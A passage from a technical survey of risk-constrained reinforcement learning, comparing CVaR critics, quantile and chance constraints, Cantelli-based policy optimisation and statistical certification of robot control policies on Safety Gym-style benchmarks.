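where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.95, this is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, a 2019 paper, had already computed CVaR in closed form from a distributional critic. Its policy takes the risk level as an input, so a user can change the level after training.

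The formula can give a CVaR that is too low or too high. Policy C from the first section costs 1 with probability 0.96 and 100 with probability 0.04. Its mean is 4.96 and its standard deviation is 19.4, so the Gaussian CVaR is 45, while the true value is 80.2. The policy would wrongly pass a limit of 50. For a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the formula gives 15.3, although no run costs more than 10. The error is more dangerous when large costs are rare, as in Policy C, and such costs are the usual reason for limiting CVaR.

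Yang and colleagues compared the two critics on a game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is roughly normal. Both critics kept the CVaR of the worst tenth of runs within the limit. In the other version, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, which gives the distribution of total cost two separate peaks. The quantile critic still met the limit, but the Gaussian critic exceeded it and was safe only when the tail fraction was 0.7 or more.

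They also tested both critics on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which each unsafe step has a cost of 1. In the PointGoal task, a robot drives to a target past hazards, and the cost limit was 25. With a tail fraction of 0.5, the Gaussian critic's policies had a CVaR of 38.3 and a return of 19.5, while the quantile critic's had a CVaR of 22.6 and a return of 9.2. In the harder CarButton task, the quantile critic's policies again met the limit, but their return was only 0.64.

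The assumption that costs are normally distributed cannot be the only reason the Gaussian critic failed. At a tail fraction of 1, the formula reduces to the mean, yet the Gaussian version still had a mean cost of 40.4 on PointGoal against the limit of 25. Its multiplier quickly settled at a small value, which suggests that the critic underestimated even the mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) instead updates the multiplier from the CVaR of completed runs. This prevents the critic's underestimates from switching off the penalty, but it again requires enough runs in the tail.

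### The tail from here and the tail of the whole run

Even a perfect critic predicts only the remaining cost. At the second step of the two-step example from the section on the augmented state, the CVaR of the remaining cost at α = 0.95 is 2 for the safe action and 6 for the gamble, whether the first step cost 0 or 4. A policy trained on these values cannot treat the two cases differently, although the best policy does.

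The multiplier has a related problem, because Yang and colleagues update it using states drawn from stored experience, not only starting states. If the agent always gambles, the CVaR is 10 at the start of a run and 6 at the second step, which average 8. With a limit of 9, the multiplier would fall even though the CVaR of the whole run is too high. They justify using stored states when discounting is strong or runs are very long, since every state is then much like a starting state, and report that it also works in practice in other conditions.

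Random starting states add another gap, between the critic's average CVaR and the CVaR over all runs. Suppose half of all room layouts always lead to a cost of 0 and the other half to a cost of 20. The critic's CVaR is exact for each layout and averages 10, but the worst 5% of all runs cost 20.

Giving both the policy and the critic the remaining budget s as an input fixes the first of these problems. The fraction of the critic's outputs above s then estimates the probability of exceeding the limit, and the average excess over s gives the term in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. To fix the second and third problems, the algorithm has to measure risk over complete runs from the actual mix of starting states.

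### Trust regions

WCSAC enforces its limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which can oscillate. A trust-region method instead solves a small constrained problem at every update and doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) applies this idea to CVaR in three steps.

1. Estimate the mean and the mean square of the cost with two critics.
2. Predict how a small change in the policy would alter both, using the ratio of new to old action probabilities.
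3. Choose the change that most improves the reward while the predicted Gaussian CVaR stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one.

If no small change to the policy meets the limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and only reduces the CVaR. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the CVaR of the new policy, assuming normally distributed costs. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the size of the policy change. They leave this penalty out of the algorithm because it would force very small steps, so the practical method has no guarantee.

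In Kim and Oh's tests on three simulated robots, TRC had the highest score, defined as reward divided by one plus the number of violations. It also met the CVaR limit on every task. But Kim and Oh computed the reported CVaRs from the mean and variance with the same Gaussian formula, so these figures can't be used to check the formula for errors. They then ran the policies on a real wheeled robot for ten episodes each. TRC hit no obstacles and earned a reward of 12.5. WCSAC also hit none but earned −0.6, and constrained policy optimisation hit an obstacle in four episodes.

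A successor, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), extends the approach to data from earlier policies. Two other methods pair constrained updates with a distributional critic. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) works with several definitions of safety. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) adds a way to choose an update when the policy cannot satisfy all its limits at once.

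### An approximate gradient for a percentile

A designer who cares only about the probability of exceeding d may give up reward by using the stricter CVaR limit. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) constrains the percentile directly, using an algorithm called quantile constrained policy optimisation (QCPO). The standard policy gradient does not apply to a percentile because a percentile is not an expected sum of step costs.

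They start from an approximate Bellman equation. Let q(x) be the percentile of the remaining cost from state x. Then

q(x) ≈ E[ w (D + γ q(x′)) ]

The weight w is proportional to the probability density, from x′, of a remaining cost of exactly (q(x) − D) / γ, and it averages 1. Next states from which the total is likely to land on the percentile therefore count most. Rearranging the equation gives each step an additional cost of

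(w − 1)(D + γ q(x′))

Adding this additional cost to D makes the percentile at the start approximately equal to an expected sum of step costs. The additional cost depends on the policy, so the algorithm computes it under the previous policy and keeps each update small.

The derivation assumes deterministic transitions and a smooth cost distribution, but two of the three test tasks place new goals at random. Jung and colleagues prove that an update will improve the true objective if the predicted improvement, minus a penalty for the size of the policy change, exceeds a bound on the approximation error. This error can accumulate over a run, and its bound contains a factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

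The weights require a density far out in the tail, where a critic's outputs are sparse. QCPO fits a smooth curve through the four highest percentiles:

P(J > z) = exp( −(z / b)^k )

This is the tail of a Weibull distribution, and the network learns b and k for each state. The exponential form comes from large-deviation theory, which describes how the probability of an unusually high average shrinks exponentially as the number of terms grows. The power of z inside the exponential is a modelling choice, and it strongly affects the tail. If 10% of runs cost more than 10, the curve puts 1% of runs above 20 when k = 1, but only 0.01% when k = 2. A normal distribution fixes the exponent at 2, which is why Jung and colleagues consider it a poor model of the tail.

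Experiments on three robot navigation tasks used a cost limit of 15 and target violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. QCPO stayed close to both targets. WCSAC met them on the simplest task and exceeded them on the other two, even though its CVaR limit should have been stricter. A method that limited only the mean cost had a violation probability of about 0.35.

### Sampled percentile gradients and the overshooting multiplier

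Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do without a model of the tail. Their algorithm, tilted quantile policy optimisation (TQPO), uses the identity

∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q)

where F(q) is the share of runs that cost at most q and f is the density of the cost. For example, if a change to the policy raises F(q) by 0.01 and the density is 0.02, the percentile falls by 0.5. Sampled runs give an estimate of ∇F(q) through the likelihood-ratio trick. The density is hard to estimate, but it is positive, so Li and colleagues leave it out and keep only the direction.

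The resulting update adds the penalty λ to every run above the current percentile estimate. (The printed formulas have the opposite sign and would penalise the runs below it.) The update resembles the chance-constrained gradient with q in place of d. At a 95% target, it penalises only about 5% of runs, even early in training, when most runs may exceed the limit.

Each update changes the multiplier λ by q − d times a step size. With a limit of d = 15 and an early percentile of q = 90, each update raises λ by 75 step sizes. The percentile cannot fall below 0, so when the policy later becomes too cautious, each update lowers λ by at most 15 step sizes. Undoing five early updates therefore takes at least 25 updates, during which the agent avoids risk so strongly that it collects little reward. An update based on the violation probability p would be even more lopsided, since p − 0.05 ranges from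 −0.05 to 0.95.

Tilting uses different step sizes for increases and decreases. Let F be the share of recent percentile estimates that are within the limit. With a smoothing constant of 0.1, the step sizes are

increase: (F + 0.1) / 1.1  and  decrease: (1 − F + 0.1) / 1.1

Early in training F is 0, so increases have a step size of 0.09 and decreases a step size of 1. The five early updates now add 34 units instead of 375, and about three updates can reverse that increase. As the policy improves, F rises and the two step sizes get closer until they are equal at F = 0.5.

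Li and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm at a target of 95%. "Safety" is the share of runs within the cost limit of 15. SimpleEnv moves the goal between fixed positions, and DynamicEnv places it at random.

| Method | SimpleEnv return | SimpleEnv safety | DynamicEnv return | DynamicEnv safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCPO | 2.1 | 97% | 3.5 | 97% |
| TQPO without tilting | 10.3 | 96% | 5.3 | 95% |
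| TQPO with a fixed tilt | 13.9 | 92% | 11.9 | 92% |
| TQPO with the adaptive tilt | 14.2 | 95% | 12.5 | 94% |

Most of the improvement over QCPO came from the sampled gradient on SimpleEnv and from tilting on DynamicEnv. The fixed tilt used a step size of 0.2 to increase λ and 0.8 to decrease it throughout, so λ stops drifting only when the percentile's average excess over the limit is four times its average shortfall. The policy therefore settles on the unsafe side, which would explain the 92%. Tilting also helped QCPO, bringing its safety down from 97% to the intended 95% on both tasks.

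On the third task, GremlinEnv, which has moving obstacles, neither method did well at this target. TQPO had a return of −0.66 at 93% safety and QCPO had −1.43 at 94%. The convergence proof for TQPO assumes that the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the policy's parameters, which is not generally true when the policy is a neural network.

### Agents too cautious to find a good policy

A cautious agent may never try the actions that lead to a safe route to a high reward. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a version of the guarded maze from the previous section. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, the long path always costs 4, and the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs (the CVaR) must not exceed 5. Only the long path reaches the goal within this limit, but WCSAC often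 learned to take neither path.

Their method, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the agent knows little about an action. While collecting data, it shifts each action towards higher values of

(mean reward + β₁ × spread) − λ (mean CVaR − β₂ × spread)

Each spread is the standard deviation across the critics, and β₁ and β₂ set the degree of optimism. ORAC also lowers λ in this expression when the optimistic estimate of the CVaR is below the limit and raises it when the estimate is above the limit. The optimism affects only which actions the agent tries. The policy it will eventually use is still trained with the cautious estimates.

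With a guard present in 15% of runs, ORAC found the long path in all ten trials and WCSAC in six. With a guard in 10% of runs, ORAC found it in eight trials and WCSAC in three. McCarthy and colleagues had to add a small bonus on the long path because agents in early experiments did not explore it enough, so optimism alone may not be enough. Like WCSAC, ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not limit violations during training.

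ORAC's gains were smaller on other tasks. On PointGoal with a limit of 10 and a tail fraction of 0.25, ORAC had a return of 32.8 and a CVaR of 10.0, compared with 32.1 and 10.6 for WCSAC. These differences are smaller than the variation between trials. On PointButton, both methods exceeded the limit at this tail fraction. In a simulation of a building with random power cuts, both met the limit, and ORAC had a better return.

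### What the Safety Gymnasium results support

Safety Gymnasium is a widely used benchmark that includes updated versions of the Safety Gym tasks. In its navigation tasks, a simulated point or car robot senses nearby objects by lidar and must reach goals, press the correct buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. Each violation adds 1 to the cost. In the velocity tasks, a simulated walking or running robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold. Runs last up to 1,000 steps, and a common limit on a run's total cost is 25.

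Most published comparisons report the mean cost, but Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the CVaR of the worst tenth of runs for five standard algorithms that limit the mean. On three navigation tasks, the CVaR was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19 on PointGoal1, within the limit of 25, but a CVaR of 139. Since costs cannot be negative, the CVaR of the worst tenth can be at most ten times the mean. Their variant of ORAC came close to this maximum on PointPush1, with a mean of 20 and a CVaR of about 200, so almost all of its cost came from a tenth of its runs.

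They also tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1, including a quantile critic and a policy that sees its remaining budget. Tightening any of them reduced the return almost to zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. McCarthy and colleagues had come close to their limit on the same task with a high return. Both limits allow a cost on 2.5% of steps, but McCarthy and colleagues used a tail fraction of 0.25 instead of 0.1, shorter runs with longer time steps, and five million training steps instead of one million. Too little training may therefore partly explain the failure.

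On the velocity tasks, the variant of ORAC met the CVaR limit in every trial on three of four tasks. On two of them, the policies stayed safe when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the optimism or the CVaR penalty. In single trials, methods that limit only the mean cost also produced safe tails when given a lower limit. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a distributional critic helps. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail of the cost distribution is controllable when runs with both low cost and high return are common. On PointButton1, only 7% of their policy's runs were within the limit.

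The number of test runs limits what these comparisons can show. A CVaR for the worst tenth of 100 runs is an average of ten numbers. If 5 of 100 runs exceed the limit, the 95% confidence interval for the violation probability is 1.6% to 11.3%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 92% and 95% safety, as in the tilting experiment, requires about 1,000 runs of each policy.

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's violation probability is below 5% requires 59 test runs without a violation. Showing that it is below 1% requires 299, and below 0.1% requires 2,995. Training several policies from different random seeds does not reduce these numbers, because each policy has its own violation probability. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 test runs for each method on Safety Gym, but these runs were divided among ten policies, so each policy was tested only 100 times.

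## Simpler constraints that imply a chance constraint

The methods so far estimate the tail of the cost distribution directly, which takes many runs or an accurate critic. A designer can instead impose a simpler condition that guarantees the chance constraint, though it also rejects some policies that satisfy the constraint. One common chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A small change to how the state is defined makes this constraint easy to handle exactly, so the designer doesn't need a stricter condition.

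### A flag for unsafe states

Adding a binary flag to the state turns a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe into a limit on an expected cost. The flag starts at 0, switches to 1 when the run first enters an unsafe state, and never switches back. The constraint cost is 1 at the step where the flag switches and 0 at every other step. A run's total cost is therefore 1 if it was ever unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability of ever being unsafe. The new MDP has at most twice as many states, and any method for constrained MDPs can handle it. If entering an unsafe state ends the run, the flag is unnecessary.

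Once the flag is 1, the constraint no longer restrains the agent, because further violations don't change the flag. This is reasonable after a crash, but when each further unsafe step does more harm, a limit on the CVaR of the number of unsafe steps fits better.

The same idea gives a recursion for the probability Z(t, x) that a fixed policy stays safe for t more steps from a safe state x:

Z(t + 1, x) = E[Z(t, x′)]

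with Z equal to 0 in every unsafe state. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, show that under mild conditions this probability eventually shrinks by the same factor at every step, whatever the starting state. A factor of 0.999 leaves only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, and a 95% chance requires a factor of about 0.99995. A violation probability δ therefore means little without the length of the run. Over an infinite run, the probability of staying safe is usually zero, so Jang and colleagues compare policies by the factor itself.

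### Adding up the steps

Many authors use Boole's inequality instead of a flag. It bounds the probability that at least one of several events occurs by the sum of their probabilities:

P(unsafe at some step) ≤ Σ P(unsafe at step t)

The sum on the right is the expected number of unsafe steps, which can be computed without tracking earlier violations. According to Wachi and colleagues, Ono and co-authors made this substitution in 2015 in a dynamic programming method for robotic space exploration.

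The sum counts a run once for every unsafe step. Suppose 4% of runs contain an unsafe episode that lasts ten steps. The probability of ever being unsafe is 0.04, but the sum is 0.4. With δ = 0.05, the policy meets the true constraint but fails the substitute, which would allow such episodes in only 0.5% of runs. The inequality is an equality if no run has more than one unsafe step. The flag gives the same result by counting only the first unsafe step in each run.

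Discounting the sum removes the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a violation, so a policy could satisfy the discounted constraint even if its probability of a violation exceeds δ.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the reward lost by using the substitute constraint. In a run with steps 0 to T, the substitute limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. The chance constraint implies a looser limit of δ(T + 1), because an unsafe run has at most T + 1 unsafe steps. The best reward under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best rewards under these two limits. The limits differ by δT, so the loss is at most λδT, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the expected number of unsafe steps at the stricter limit.

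The proof assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. With T = 99, δ = 0.05 and λ = 2, the loss is at most 9.9 units of reward. A smaller δ doesn't necessarily reduce this bound, because λ may rise as δ falls.

### Planning and policy gradients

RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) is a search algorithm that handles chance constraints when the agent can't fully observe the state. Such an agent may not know whether it has already been unsafe, so it can only track the probability that it has. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that both RAO* and the method of Ono and co-authors require a known model.

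*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* limits the probability of reaching a failure state. Much like AlphaZero, its algorithm searches a tree of possible futures, guided by a predictor trained through interaction. A linear program then selects actions that respect the risk limit. The tests included problems with around a million states.

Policy gradients need neither a known model nor a search. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive the slope of the probability of staying safe:

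∇P(safe) = E[ 1{the whole run is safe} ∇log p(τ) ]

They present it as the first explicit gradient for such a constraint, but the chance-constrained gradient of Chow and colleagues already covers this case when J is the number of unsafe steps and d = 1. The earlier formula uses only the unsafe runs and the later one uses only the safe runs, but their averages differ only in sign because ∇log p(τ) averages to zero over all runs.

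The noise can differ greatly, though. When 95% of runs are safe, the later formula has 19 times as many nonzero terms. If ∇log p(τ) is about equally large in safe and unsafe runs, the formula's mean square is also 19 times as high, although the average is the same. Early in training, nearly every run may be unsafe, and its estimate is then almost always zero. In a navigation task with five obstacles, Chen and colleagues trained one policy in 40,000 episodes, but a test across many penalty weights needed up to two million.

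Their 2023 paper reduces this problem by replacing the indicator at each step with the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise, and the second is a critic's estimate of the probability of staying safe after the current action. A run that fails at step 50 can still inform the updates for earlier actions. The paper's variance theorem supports the change but leaves out the factor ∇log p(τ), so it doesn't prove that the gradient is less noisy.

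Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a lunar landing task in which the craft had to stay below a speed limit for the whole run in at least 95% of runs. An unconstrained policy stayed below the limit in 84.3% of runs, and a policy with a limit on cumulative cost did so in 89.0%. The original gradient reached 93.3%, and the version with a critic reached 95.3% with a return close to that of the unconstrained policy.

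This comparison doesn't measure the loss from Boole's inequality. Any policy that met the strict substitute would have been safe in at least 95% of runs, so the cumulative baseline either had a looser limit or failed to meet the strict one. Their navigation test is more informative. They trained policies with many fixed penalty weights and evaluated each on 500 runs. At the same level of safety, the policies trained on the probability of staying safe generally got more reward.

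On CarGoal1, a Safety Gym task, the version with a critic had a return of 14.62 and a safety score of 99.06%, compared with 7.85 and 89.38% for the cumulative baseline. Each method had ten policies, each evaluated five times. If each evaluation was a single run, the share of safe runs would be a multiple of 2%, so the scores probably measure something else, such as the share of safe steps.

### When failure is cheap

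Even an exact chance constraint can produce a policy that fails on purpose in some runs. Suppose an agent must succeed in at least 25% of runs. In each run, it can either give up with no penalty or make an attempt, which carries a penalty of 1 and succeeds half the time. The policy that meets this requirement with the lowest expected penalty chooses at random, making an attempt with probability 1/2 and giving up otherwise.

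*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect with a simulated robot that must reach a target within 15 steps without hitting an obstacle. Movement has a cost, and the robot must succeed with probability 0.6. Under the standard constraint, it often stayed near the start, and its failed runs had an average cost below 1 in all four test environments. Its successful runs followed long, cautious routes.

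They argue that the battery use of a crashed aircraft is irrelevant, so the objective should count only successful runs. Ignoring the cost of failed runs would create another bad incentive, because the agent could remove an expensive run from the average by crashing. Their version lets the agent decide at the end whether a run counts, and a run that doesn't count contributes to neither the cost nor the required success probability. For a given multiplier λ, the best rule is to count a run if it succeeded and cost less than λ, so the agent gains nothing from a deliberate crash. To apply this rule, the agent needs the safety flag and the cost so far in its state.

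The table shows the mean cost of successful runs.

| Environment | Standard objective, dynamic programming | New objective, dynamic programming | New objective, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

With dynamic programming, the new objective reduced the average energy used in successful runs in every environment, most of all where a risky shortcut was available. It raised the average over all runs, for example from 9.46 to 11.39 in the slit environment, because failed runs now used energy too. The standard objective remains the right one if the energy used in failed runs also matters to the operator.

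Dynamic programming used a grid of 50 × 50 × 225 states and took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes and never found the shortcut through the slit. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the cause may be their training schedule, which starts from the safest policy and relaxes it gradually. They also prove a bound on the loss of safety caused by the grid, and a designer can add this bound to the required probability. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

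### Three bounds on the total cost

The exact approach to enforcing a limit on the cumulative cost, P(J > d) ≤ δ, requires the state to include the remaining budget. Three classical conditions guarantee the same limit using one or two averages instead.

Markov's inequality applies when costs are never negative. Every run with J ≥ d contributes at least d to the total, so E[J] ≥ d P(J ≥ d). The chance constraint therefore holds if

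E[J] ≤ δd

Boole's inequality is the special case in which J counts unsafe steps and d = 1. This condition replaces a chance constraint with an ordinary limit on the mean. A power-grid test in the next section measures the drawback of this replacement.

Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of J, and suppose that d is above μ by a gap k. For any b ≥ 0, a run with J ≥ d has (J − μ + b)² ≥ (k + b)². Markov's inequality for this squared quantity gives

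P(J ≥ d) ≤ (σ² + b²) / (k + b)²

The right-hand side is smallest at b = σ²/k, where it equals σ² / (σ² + k²). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the condition

μ + σ √(1/δ − 1) ≤ d

The CVaR condition comes from applying Markov's inequality to the excess over a threshold ν below d. A run that exceeds d has an excess of more than d − ν, so

P(J > d) ≤ E[(J − ν)⁺] / (d − ν)

The right-hand side is at most δ exactly when ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / δ ≤ d. Choosing ν to minimize the left side of this inequality gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev form of CVaR(J) ≤ d at α = 1 − δ. If costs are non-negative, setting ν = 0 gives Markov's condition, so the CVaR condition is never stricter than Markov's.

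The table shows the smallest limit that each condition can certify at δ = 0.05. The first example is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The second is policy C from the first section, whose cost is 1 with probability 0.96 and 100 with probability 0.04.

| Condition | Normal cost | Policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 40 | 99.2 |
| Cantelli | 6.36 | 89.5 |
| CVaR | 4.06 | 80.2 |
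| Exact percentile | 3.64 | 1 |

A normal cost can be negative, so its Markov figure only illustrates the scale. At a limit of 4.06, the normal cost exceeds the limit in about 2% of runs, so the CVaR condition leaves more than half of the 5% allowance unused. At a limit of 6.36, it does so in only about 6.5 runs per million.

Cantelli's condition can't be loosened without information beyond the mean and variance. A cost that equals 6.36 in exactly 5% of runs and 1.77 in the rest has the same mean and standard deviation as the normal cost. Tangri and Calliess note that the condition is equivalent to a CVaR limit for the worst distribution with the given mean and variance. So any policy that meets the condition also meets the CVaR limit for its actual cost distribution.

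Cantelli's condition can be stricter than Markov's when severe costs are rare, because the variance is then large compared with the mean. For example, suppose J is 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, and the allowed violation probability is 0.05. Markov's condition then guarantees the chance constraint for a cost limit as low as 2, while Cantelli's requires a limit of at least about 13.9.

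### Cantelli constrained policy optimisation

Tangri and Calliess build an algorithm, which they call Canary, on two conditions:

(1/δ − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)²  and  μ ≤ d

The second is necessary because squaring removes the sign of d − μ, so a policy whose mean is far above the limit could satisfy the first.

The mean is an expected sum of step costs, but the variance is not. Canary therefore estimates E[J²] and subtracts μ². Let y be the cost so far. Without discounting, a step with cost D raises the square of the running total by

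D² + 2yD

For costs of 4 and then 2, these amounts are 16 and 20, which add up to 6² = 36. When the state includes y, E[J²] is an expected sum of step costs, so a critic can learn it in the usual way.

Canary's update works like that of TRC, the trust-region method from the previous section, but replaces the Gaussian CVaR limit with the two conditions above. Canary estimates the current mean and variance from batch averages of J and J², and uses critics to predict how a small change in the policy would affect them. It finds the best change using linear approximations of both conditions, then shortens the step if the new policy fails a constraint check.

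Like TRC, Canary ignores the reward if no small change can meet all its limits. If no small change can meet even the mean limit, Canary reduces the mean. Otherwise, it reduces the violation of the Cantelli condition while keeping the mean within its limit.

Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one ordinary update can violate the conditions. The bound does not account for errors in the estimates and contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for costs. They use γ = 1 in their experiments, which makes the bound infinite.

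They also compare the sampling noise of three kinds of constraint. Only runs in the tail contribute to a direct estimate of the violation probability or to a CVaR estimate, so both become noisier as bad runs become rarer (see the section on rare bad trajectories). The Cantelli condition uses the mean and variance, to which every run with a positive cost contributes. If every run has some cost, it can therefore use the whole batch, however small δ is. In a test on a small grid world, the direct and CVaR estimates became noisier as δ shrank, while the noise of the Cantelli estimate stayed flat.

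The theory assumes that a few extreme runs do not dominate the averages. Suppose the cost J is 100 in 0.1% of runs and 1 in the rest. About 90% of batches of 100 runs would contain no large cost and give an estimated variance of zero, so the Cantelli condition would hold in those batches for any limit above 1.

The main experiments used δ = 0.02 and 30 training runs per method. The tasks were EcoAnt, a four-legged robot with a limited battery (cost limit 150); PointGoal, a navigation task with hazards (cost limit 100); and IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles to avoid (cost limit 5.5). One baseline is constrained policy optimisation (CPO) with a direct limit on the violation probability. CVaR-CPO limits CVaR using a distributional critic. All figures are from the second half of training.

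| Task | Method | Violation probability | Training runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
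| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, though on PointGoal it only tied with CVaR-CPO in the share of training runs within the limit. A method that combines a CVaR limit with proximal policy optimisation did worse, with 3%, 47% and 0% of its training runs within the limit. Since a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint, the failures of the CVaR methods must come from estimation or optimisation errors.

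The guarantee doesn't explain Canary's success on EcoAnt and PointGoal either. At δ = 0.02, the Cantelli condition requires the cost limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. The median distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and every training run on these tasks violated the condition on average. At these distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 2.6% on EcoAnt and 3.8% on PointGoal. The policies kept it within 2% because the inequality overstates the risk for the cost distributions they produced. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 training runs ended inside the Cantelli limit and left some of the permitted risk unused.

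A normal approximation would instead have underestimated the observed violation probability, by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and about 30,000 on PointGoal. The Gaussian critics in the previous section also rely on the assumption of normality.

### When a conservative bound is worth its price

Conservative bounds are attractive because averages change smoothly with the policy and every run with a cost helps to estimate them. This is most useful when costs build up in small amounts over most runs, as with energy use or wear. Canary's violation probability also fluctuated less than any other method's in the experiments, which matters if the operator may stop training at any time.

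These stricter constraints reduce reward. On EcoAnt, Canary used a tenth of the permitted risk and earned 81, while CPO earned 203 at a violation probability of 3%. CPO broke the limit, so the difference of 122 overstates the loss, and a fair test would have given CPO a slightly stricter target. Cantelli's margin grows quickly as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.001, the limit must be 31.6 standard deviations above the mean cost. For a normally distributed cost, the exact constraint requires only 3.1 and CVaR 3.4. To satisfy the Cantelli constraint, a policy whose mean cost is half the limit would need a standard deviation below 1/63 of the limit.

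A bound can also make a feasible problem look impossible. Policy C exceeds a limit of 50 in only 4% of runs, which is acceptable at δ = 0.05, but it fails all three conditions. If every useful policy resembles C, a Lagrange multiplier will keep rising and Canary will keep ignoring the reward. The designer can't tell from training alone whether the task is impossible or the bound is too strict.

Counting violations in fresh runs, as described in the previous section, can settle this for a particular policy. It also lets a designer relax the bound during training. In a separate experiment on IcyLake, Canary's violation probability settled at between a quarter and a half of each chosen δ, so training with a δ of 0.04 might have met a 2% limit and earned more reward. The designer would then rely on the test runs for evidence of safety, which seems reasonable because the trained policies on two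 of the three tasks did not satisfy the bound anyway.

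## Guarantees when the transition probabilities must be learned

Test runs can certify a single fixed policy even when the transition probabilities are unknown. Choosing among many policies is harder because the data must support a guarantee for whichever policy the algorithm selects.

### Testing a finished policy

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's violation probability is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 test runs without a violation. In general, n runs without a violation give an upper bound of about 3/n, because a policy with violation probability p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of producing no violations in n runs, and this falls to 0.05 at about p = 3/n. If one run violates the limit, showing the same bound takes about 4,740 runs.

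The test often rejects policies that satisfy the constraint. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.0005, half the allowed amount, completes 3,000 runs without a violation only 22% of the time.

A pass applies only to the tested policy, because another policy may visit states that the test runs never reached. Choosing among policies by their test results also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies on separate runs, and each has a violation probability just above 0.001. Each passes with a probability of about 5%, so the probability that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the 5% error probability equally among the 20 policies restores the guarantee but doubles the test to about 6,000 runs per policy. This is practical for 20 policies, but a problem with 176 states and five actions has about 10¹²³ deterministic policies, which is too many to test.

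### One dataset for every policy

Lu and Yi estimate the transition probabilities once and use the estimates to bound the violation probability of every policy. They assume known costs and rewards, and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The learner uses the simulator to draw N next states for each state-action pair.

Their certificate is a table of violation probabilities. Let q(x, b, h) be the probability that a run in state x at step h, with b units of budget left, overspends by the cut-off step. The budget is rounded in the safe direction, as in the section on the augmented state. For a fixed policy that takes action a, with a rounded charge of w units,

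q(x, b, h) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) q(x′, b − w, h + 1)

At the cut-off, q is 1 if the run has overspent and 0 otherwise. Because the learner doesn't know P, it uses the worst distribution p in a confidence set around the observed frequencies:

q(x, b, h) = max over p of Σ p(x′) q(x′, b − w, h + 1)

The set contains every p for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from p is at most

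κ = ( (m − 1) ln(N + 1) + ln(SA / ζ) ) / N

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the largest number of possible next states for any state-action pair, and ζ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

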